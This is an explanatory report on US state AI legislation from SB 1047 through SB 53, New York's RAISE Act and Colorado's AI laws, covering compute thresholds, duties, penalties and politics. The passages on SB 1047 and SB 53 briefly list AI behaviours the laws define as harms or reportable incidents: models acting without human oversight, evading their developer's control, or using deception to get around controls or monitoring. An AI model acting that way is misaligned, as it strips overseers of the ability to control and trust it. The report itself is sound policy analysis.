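# US state AI laws after SB 1047: rules for the largest developers and rules for deployed systems

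## Two starting points in 2024: the SB 1047 veto and the Colorado AI Act

US state legislatures took up broad laws on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2024, when Congress had enacted no comprehensive AI law. Two bills from that year represent the two approaches states have followed since. California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) would have put safety duties on companies that train very large AI models, to prevent disasters such as an attack with a biological weapon. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, put duties on companies that build or use AI for decisions about people, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan, to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado bill in May 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September.

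The bills applied to different stages in the life of an AI system. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts by running data through the model. One model can write poems, screen job applicants and look for flaws in software. SB 1047 would have regulated the making of the model, however people later used it. The Colorado Act regulated a kind of use and applied to models of any size.

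### How a compute threshold works

A law aimed at very large models needs a measure of size. SB 1047 used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model, and set its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, or a 1 followed by 26 zeros. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had already used the same number, requiring companies to notify the government about models above it (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25.

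For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program calculates how to correct the parameter. A model of 500 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. A model of 20 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24, about an eightieth of the threshold.

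Companies already do this arithmetic for regulators. The European Commission (2025) attached an annex on training compute to its guidelines for general-purpose models, and *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies two methods from the EU guidance. The first is the formula above, except that for a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token, it counts only the active ones. The second multiplies the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak the chips actually reach. Training the larger Thomson model took about 4.6 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/200 of the 10^26 threshold. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, ten thousand of them would need about a year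 to reach 10^26.

Heim and Koessler give several reasons for using training compute as the measure. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, which can do more damage through misuse or failure. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts small companies. The most practical reason is that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. But they call compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They recommend using a threshold as a first filter to select models for testing and closer scrutiny, and say that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a developer must adopt.

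### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) combined the compute threshold with a cost threshold. It would have applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations to train at a cost above $100 million, calculated at average cloud-computing prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) would have become the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year. The dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation, so the agency could not have extended the law to cheap models by lowering the compute thresholds.

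The duties all concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined as:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
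- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

The bill required a developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down fully, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and under what conditions it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the state attorney general the full text on request. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited release if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained.

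These duties extended to copies and modified versions of the model, which mattered most for developers who publish their model weights. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, but the testing duty had no such limit, so developers had to consider how other people might modify the model.

SB 1047 would also have required an independent auditor to examine each developer's compliance every year, starting in 2026. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement to the attorney general, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting on its own in ways no user requested. The bill protected employees who reported dangers and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's regulations. It required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers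 who rented enough capacity to train a covered model. A cluster at the bill's minimum size, 10^20 operations per second, could in theory pass the 10^26-operation threshold in under twelve days.

Only the attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking these safety rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model with $100 million in training compute, that would have been $10 million or $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought court orders and damages, including punitive damages. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have compared the quality of its protocol with those of companies with comparably powerful models, and a good protocol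 would have helped the developer's case but not decided it.

Both houses passed the bill, 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and Encode Justice sponsored it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported it. Much of the technology industry opposed it, judging by the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the veto. Its president, Jennifer Barrera, called AI safety rules "critical" but said this bill "would have stifled AI innovation" and endangered the state's position as the industry's global hub.

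### The veto message and the reply

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* of September 29, 2024, Governor Newsom (2024) presented the dispute as a choice between regulating models based on their cost and computation and regulating systems based on their actual risks, regardless of those figures. He made two main objections to regulating based on cost and computation.

Governor Gavin Newsom had two main objections to SB 1047. The first was that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger. He wrote that the bill, by covering only the most expensive models, could give the public a "false sense of security", since "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". The second was that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions"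 if a large system performed them.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but remained open to state regulation of catastrophic risk. In his veto message, he agreed with the bill's author that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", called for safety protocols and enforceable penalties, and allowed that a California-only approach may be warranted, "especially absent federal action by Congress". He said any such law must be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities are developing.

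The two objections call for different remedies. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a legislature should widen the law or replace the compute threshold with tests of what a model can do. If the law places heavy duties on harmless uses of large models, the legislature should narrow it or write a different law about uses. A law about uses such as hiring and lending would not address the risk that a small model helps someone make a pathogen.

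Research gives Newsom considerable support on small models. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that researchers have strong incentives to get the same performance from less computation, and that small models trained on smaller datasets can also set the frontier of capability. Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth five to twenty times as much compute. The link between training compute and capability has weakened further since the veto. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that newer models gain much of their ability from extra computation while answering a question and from training data generated by other models. They still regard compute as the best measure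 available before a model's release, and suggest using it to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models for scrutiny.

The objection about use describes the bill less accurately. SB 1047 had no rules for ordinary functions such as summarizing an email. It was concerned with whether the model as a whole could help cause mass casualties or enormous damage, and a developer cannot judge that from the intended use, because other people may use the model differently. Newsom was right, though, that the whole set of duties followed from size. A developer whose tests found no danger would still have had to undergo the audits, maintain the shutdown capability and file the yearly statements. The bill therefore relied on size more than Heim and Koessler recommend. They would use it as a first filter and let regulators lift precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

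Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator from San Francisco who wrote the bill, replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He summarized the governor's case as "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and called the suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He also said the governor's office could have raised these points while legislators still had time to amend the text. His main argument was that, without the bill, companies building extremely powerful systems faced only their own unenforceable voluntary commitments while Congress remained paralyzed. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund added that catastrophic threats may appear quickly, which made the veto a "dangerous gamble". Wiener had made a similar case for acting early before the veto, saying "Let's not wait for something bad to happen",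 as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

None of this directly addresses the point about small models. Wiener's best available answer was probably that a law covering the largest models does not rule out another for small ones, and that new and poorly understood abilities had tended to appear in the largest models first. The following year, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law for large developers.

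### The Colorado AI Act as passed

Newsom faulted SB 1047 for ignoring critical decisions and sensitive settings. Four months earlier, Colorado had enacted a law focused on such decisions. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the bill was introduced on April 10, 2024, passed the House 41–22 on May 8, won final passage in the Senate 28–7 the same day, and was signed by Governor Polis on May 17. Most duties were to begin on February 1, 2026. The National Law Review reported that Polis signed with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" the law before then. Legislators replaced it in 2026, before it took effect.

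The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined three linked terms. A consequential decision meant one with a material effect on a Colorado resident's access to education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on the cost or terms of these. A high-risk system meant an AI system that made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in making it. An AI output counted as a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome, so a score that a manager read before deciding could be enough. Algorithmic discrimination meant unlawful differential treatment or impact, resulting from the use of an AI system, that disfavored people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Spreadsheets, spam filters and similar everyday software fell outside the law unless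 they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

The Act contained no compute or revenue threshold. Whether a system was high-risk depended on its use, so a simple statistical program that ranks tenants could qualify, while the largest language model in the world did not if nobody used it for decisions of this kind. The original bill would have made developers of general-purpose models document their design choices and training data and adopt a copyright policy, according to a summary in an amended print of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). The enacted text has none of those provisions.

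Both developers and deployers, the businesses that use a high-risk system, owed consumers "reasonable care" against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Take a property company with 200 employees that buys software to score rental applications:

1. The software's developer gives the company documentation on the kinds of training data, the system's known limitations, how the developer tested it for discrimination, and how people should use and monitor it. The developer also posts a public summary of its high-risk systems.
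2. The property company, as deployer, runs a risk management program. The Act names a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, as one benchmark. The company completes an impact assessment at least once a year, and again within 90 days after a substantial modification of the system becomes available.
3. Before deciding on an application, the company tells the applicant that it uses the system and for what purpose.
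4. If it turns the applicant down, it states the principal reasons, the system's part in the decision, and the type and source of the data. The applicant can correct wrong data and appeal, with review by a human where technically feasible.
5. If the company discovers that the system has discriminated, it notifies the attorney general within 90 days. A developer that learns of discrimination must also warn its other known customers.

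Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not need the risk program, the impact assessment or the website statement if they did not train the system on their own data, used it as the developer intended, and gave consumers the developer's assessment. They still had to use reasonable care, notify consumers and offer an appeal.

Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, under the state's consumer protection law, and it gave individuals no right to sue for violations. A company that followed the Act's procedures had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so the attorney general would have to prove otherwise. This was more generous than SB 1047, under which a court would have treated a good protocol as only one consideration. A company could also defend itself by showing that it had found and corrected the violation through testing, user feedback or internal review, and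 that it otherwise followed a recognized risk framework.

### What each law would have missed

SB 1047 would not have applied to a résumé-ranking tool that marks down women if its developer had built it on the 20-billion-parameter model in the example above. A larger model would have made little difference, because discrimination in hiring was not a "critical harm" under the bill. The developer would have had to test whether the model could help with weapons and cyberattacks, but could have met every duty in the bill without checking how it ranks women. Under Colorado's AI Act, the same tool was clearly a high-risk system.

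A model that gives precise instructions for disabling a city's water supply makes no decision about any individual's job, loan or home, so in Colorado it was not a high-risk system, however powerful it was. The only general duty that still applied was to tell consumers they were interacting with AI, where that was not obvious. Even for high-risk systems, the duty of care covered only discrimination. If a system wrongly turned down rental applicants from every group at the same rate, the rules on notice, correction and appeal would have applied, but there would have been no duty to prevent the errors.

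Neither law would have covered a small specialized model that helps design pathogens. Such a model falls below SB 1047's compute threshold, and a use-based law like Colorado's does not apply because the model makes no consequential decisions. Newsom warned about this kind of model in his veto message.

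## California and New York keep the large-developer threshold, 2025 to March 2026

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because the bill judged models by their size. A year later, on September 29, 2025, he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a bill with that threshold in December. California changed what developers above the threshold must do, and New York followed in 2026. SB 1047 would have imposed yearly audits, a shutdown requirement and a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report information, and most of that work falls on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

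### The governor's expert group

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead a working group on frontier models. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on June 17, 2025. The report endorses no particular bill. It recommends an approach it calls "trust but verify", in which the state would rely on companies' expertise about their own models but require them to disclose how they manage risks. The state would also give outsiders ways to check, including independent evaluations, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

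Newsom had asked for a law based on evidence, and the group found the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. For example, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that they were needed. But the group also found that models needed less training compute than before to reach a given level of performance.

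Bommasani and colleagues describe four things a threshold can measure:

- the developer, for example its number of employees or its revenue;
- the cost of the model, in computation or money;
- the model's abilities, such as its score on a test of finding software flaws;
- the model's impact, such as its number of commercial users or its use in hiring.

The group advises lawmakers to choose a measure that fits the law's purpose. A model's compute can be measured before release but its impact can't, so a rule about how to train a model can't depend on how many people later use it. Outsiders must also be able to check who is covered. The group warns that few companies may comply if they can decide for themselves whether the rules apply to them, and cites an earlier New York AI policy that allowed this.

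Like Heim and Koessler, the group thinks training compute works best as a first filter. It finds ability tests and measures of impact promising, but experts do not yet agree on which tests to trust, and developers who publish their models' weights may not know who uses the models. It also cautions against general measures of company size, because small companies can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

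SB 53 partly follows this advice by combining compute with revenue. A large retailer that experiments with AI meets the revenue threshold but not the compute threshold, so the law does not apply to it. The combination does not address a small company with a dangerous model.

### What SB 53 requires

The definitions and duties below come from the enacted text of California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

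The compute total includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training through rewards) or other material modification. A company that uses 9 × 10^25 operations in its first training run and 2 × 10^25 on later modifications has therefore made a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power the company itself has used or intends to use, so a business that lightly fine-tunes another company's model probably does not qualify.

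Most duties concern catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
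- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can find in similar form elsewhere, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company tests for dangerous abilities, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and manages risks from using its models internally. The company reviews the framework every year and publishes any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

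The state does not set a standard for these safeguards, but a company that breaks the commitments in its published framework violates the law. This gives companies a reason to make vague commitments, which are hard to break.

When any frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

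**Incident reports.** Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
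- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, deception is the only kind of incident that developers must report even if nobody has been harmed. If hackers steal a model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft.

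Frontier developers may not retaliate against an employee who works on the risk of critical safety incidents and who reports a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

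The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, who can be fined for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow their own frameworks. The law penalizes broken disclosure duties and leaves existing legal remedies for harm in place. San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, instead treated the fine as the price of a disaster, dividing the maximum by 50 deaths to get $20,000 per life.

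From January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but only the Legislature can change them. The department must consider how early companies can tell whether the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. Both were criteria in the working group's report.

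### Who shaped SB 53

The advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project and its allies argued that the bill covered only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on training, and required little beyond what those companies already did voluntarily. Senator Wiener, the bill's author, likewise emphasized in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that it applied to a small number of well-resourced companies.

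Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, 2025. Anthropic (2025) argued that without it, competition could push AI companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs, and supported the exemptions for start-ups. It also warned that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models, and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the bill was well balanced partly because it separated large companies from small ones. He did not want Anthropic to stifle competition or be accused of doing so.

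In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked California to accept other commitments in place of its own rules (Lehane, 2025). A developer would comply by signing the European Union's Code of Practice for AI or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. Lehane argued that federal evaluators have national security expertise and access to sensitive information that a state lacks. This is a good reason to leave some testing to federal agencies, but a weaker reason to drop public disclosure, because a testing agreement need not require the developer to publish anything. OpenAI got a small part of what it wanted in SB 53, which lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal incident-reporting standards that are about as strict as California's or stricter. The law has no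 such option for the EU code or for the framework and transparency duties.

Industry groups opposed the bill or asked for changes. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Business Software Alliance among the opponents. It also quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, which objected to an earlier draft's threshold of $100 million in compute costs. In an argument similar to Newsom's veto message, the association said the threshold should instead depend on a model's abilities, setting and use. It added that detailed safety protocols would burden start-ups. The final bill largely removed that burden but did not resolve the concern about the risks of small models.

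Legislators narrowed SB 53 to answer such objections, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and took away the attorney general's power to adjust who was covered. They made the bill stricter in one way, by lowering the casualty figure in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50.

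It is not clear who asked for each change. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came from discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener's staff said they could not answer questions about who made individual edits.

Some safety advocates thought the result too weak. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on threats to civilization, objected most strongly to the narrower rule on stolen weights, calling such theft a "huge, huge red flag". Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project explained that someone with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. This criticism is persuasive because incident reports are most useful as early warnings, and a rule that requires a report only after an injury loses much of that value.

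### Three versions of the RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began as a stricter bill by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, which the legislature passed in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It would have prohibited them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage through a weapon of mass destruction or a model's own criminal conduct. It would also have let state officials read most of what a company redacted from its public safety protocol.

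The bill also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its own training compute cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that New York governors can sign a bill in return for later changes called chapter amendments. The text she signed was therefore still the June bill. She objected in a memorandum that this bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

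Hochul had opened negotiations by offering SB 53 almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and reportedly threatened a veto. Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a requirement to describe safety measures "in detail", which makes vague frameworks harder to defend. They lost the compute-cost test, the coverage of distilled models and the ban on unsafe releases. Gounardes accused "tech and venture capital" of trying to write their own safety laws, but did not name any firms. Legislators had already removed third-party audits and whistleblower rules before they passed the bill. Bores's office said existing labor law covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

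Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The table compares the laws.

| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Distilled models below 10^26 operations | Some covered | Not covered | Not covered |
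| Ban on unreasonably dangerous releases | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Theft of weights before any injury | Reportable if it shows increased risk of critical harm | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |
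| In force | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 |

The amended law still goes beyond California's in some respects. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. The office can issue rules and consider further reporting requirements. Large frontier developers must register with it, disclose major owners and pay its running costs. The 72 hours for reporting an incident begin once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred.

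### A start-up above the compute threshold

Consider a start-up that spends $150 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and had $50 million in revenue last year. It has no large affiliates. Under SB 53 it is a frontier developer, but not a large one. It must:

- publish the basic transparency report when it releases the model;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency;
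- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- respect the whistleblower rules and tell the employees they cover about their rights.

The start-up does not have to write a frontier AI framework, publish risk assessments, submit confidential summaries of internal risks or set up an anonymous reporting channel. It faces no fine under SB 53 if it fails to report an incident, although an employee who suffers retaliation can sue. From 2027 it will have similar reporting duties in New York, with the 72-hour deadline, but will not have to register or help pay for the new office. Under the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, its spending on compute would have made it a large developer with the full set of duties.

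The start-up's duties can change even if its model stays the same. If a company with billions in revenue buys a controlling stake, the start-up becomes a large frontier developer. If it stays independent and its revenue rises to $600 million in 2027, it must meet the full duties from January 2028.

### Does the revenue threshold make sense?

The main argument for a revenue threshold is that it protects companies without the staff or income for extensive compliance work. Because the threshold is based on the whole company's revenue, a business also can't avoid the duties by placing its AI lab in a small subsidiary or by spending less on each frontier model.

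But a start-up that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can probably afford to write a safety framework. Route Fifty notes that many AI developers raise millions or billions in venture capital while earning little or nothing, and that the original test would have covered companies in countries such as China, where revenues are generally lower. Spending on training is probably a better guide than revenue to whether a company can afford the duties. Its weaknesses are that computing prices change and that outsiders may find a company's spending hard to check.

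Cheap and distilled models fall outside these laws because they are trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so removing the revenue threshold would not bring them in. Even a large frontier developer's framework need not cover its own smaller models. The whistleblower rules, however, protect employees who report catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models. The original RAISE Act would have covered some smaller models, but only those distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. A developer that found a cheaper way to train a dangerous model from scratch would still have fallen outside the law.

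California's legislators acknowledged this limit in SB 53's findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

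## Colorado's law is delayed, challenged and replaced, 2024 to 2026

Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect. Legislators postponed it in 2025, a federal court halted its enforcement in April 2026 with the state's agreement, and the legislature replaced it the next month. The new law, Senate Bill 26-189, still requires companies to tell people when software has influenced an important decision about them, but it drops the 2024 act's requirement to check the software for discrimination.

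### Delay in Colorado, pressure from Washington

Governor Polis signed the Act with reservations, including that it could "deter competition in an open market", according to KUNC (2026), a Colorado public radio station. Five other leading Colorado Democrats voiced similar concerns, including Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose office would have had to enforce the Act.

Colorado legislators tried twice in 2025 to rewrite the law. In the spring, Senator Robert Rodriguez, its main sponsor, introduced a bill to narrow it, but the bill died in committee in May. In a special session that August, legislators could agree only to move the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

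On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cited Colorado's law as an example of ideological bias, arguing that a ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid differences between groups.

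The Act did not require any particular output, and a company could often meet its duty of care by dropping a criterion that does not predict job performance. Trump's objection is stronger when a criterion does predict performance but still disadvantages a group. A company unsure what the law allows might then make its tool less accurate to be safe.

### The xAI lawsuit

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed a court case. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued Weiser on April 9, 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. xAI argued that the Act would force developers to abandon the search for objective truth and promote Colorado's views on matters such as racial justice. Its complaint also quoted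 the criticisms by Polis, Weiser and the other Democrats.

The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. It had never before intervened in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Its legal theory rests on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex:

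1. The Act required deployers to monitor their systems for differences in results between groups.
2. Such differences will inevitably appear.
3. Deployers who fear liability will adjust their systems until the differences disappear, which means taking race and sex into account.
4. The state would therefore be pressing companies to discriminate.

The department also objected to the Act's exemption for uses of AI meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". This is probably its stronger point, because the exemption expressly allowed some differences in treatment and not others. The department's broader theory would reach well beyond AI, because federal employment law has long prohibited hiring criteria that disadvantage a group without a business reason, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Employers can often comply without considering anyone's race,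 by removing the criterion for everyone.

No court has ruled on these arguments. xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked for a pause, and a magistrate judge granted it on April 27. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from enforcing the Act or opening an investigation until the court decides xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. The bar covers any violation that occurs up to 14 days after that decision. It also applies to any replacement passed in the same legislative session.

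### Repeal, and a lawsuit still open

Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. According to Colorado House Democrats, many of its provisions came from a task force he had convened. Rodriguez sponsored it with the Senate president, James Coleman, who called it "reasonable for businesses to comply with" in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

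The new law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must adopt detailed rules by that date. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the attorney general's office filed draft rules on August 11 and issued a revised draft on October 6, ahead of a public hearing scheduled for October 26. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups at the hearing asked for more time to comply.

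xAI's case remains open. The company has 28 days after the final rules to request an injunction, and the docket showed no such request as of mid-November 2026. If the attorney general adopts the rules on December 31, xAI has until January 28, 2027, to file. The court will then need time to decide. Companies will therefore have legal duties from January 1 that the state cannot yet enforce, and it will not be able to punish violations from that period later.

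xAI may also have to rewrite its complaint, because the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exemption are both gone. The new law excludes general-purpose chatbots if their developers do not market them for consequential decisions and prohibit such use in their terms. xAI could probably keep Grok outside the law this way.

### How the 2026 law works

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT). ADMT processes personal data and produces output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The main duties apply only when ADMT "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means the output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking candidates or limiting the options. The 2024 Act required only that the output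 assist in the decision and be capable of changing it. The bill covers mostly the same fields as the 2024 Act but drops legal services.

The law sets out these duties:

- **Documentation.** Developers give deployers a description of the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, limitations and categories of training data, with instructions for monitoring and human review. They must also tell deployers about significant updates.
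- **Notice before use.** Deployers tell people that they use ADMT in the decision. A prominent public notice, such as a link near an application form, is enough.
- **Explanation.** Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, such as a rejection or much worse loan terms, the deployer describes the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It also explains how to ask for more, including the tool's name and developer and the sources of the personal data.
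- **Correction.** People can correct inaccurate personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores.
- **Human review.** People can ask a trained person with authority to overturn the decision to reconsider it. The reviewer must look at the available primary evidence and must not simply accept the tool's output. Deployers owe this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If a company can still correct a violation, the attorney general must normally give it 60 days to do so before suing. Companies that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly have no right to this cure period, which ends for all companies in 2030.

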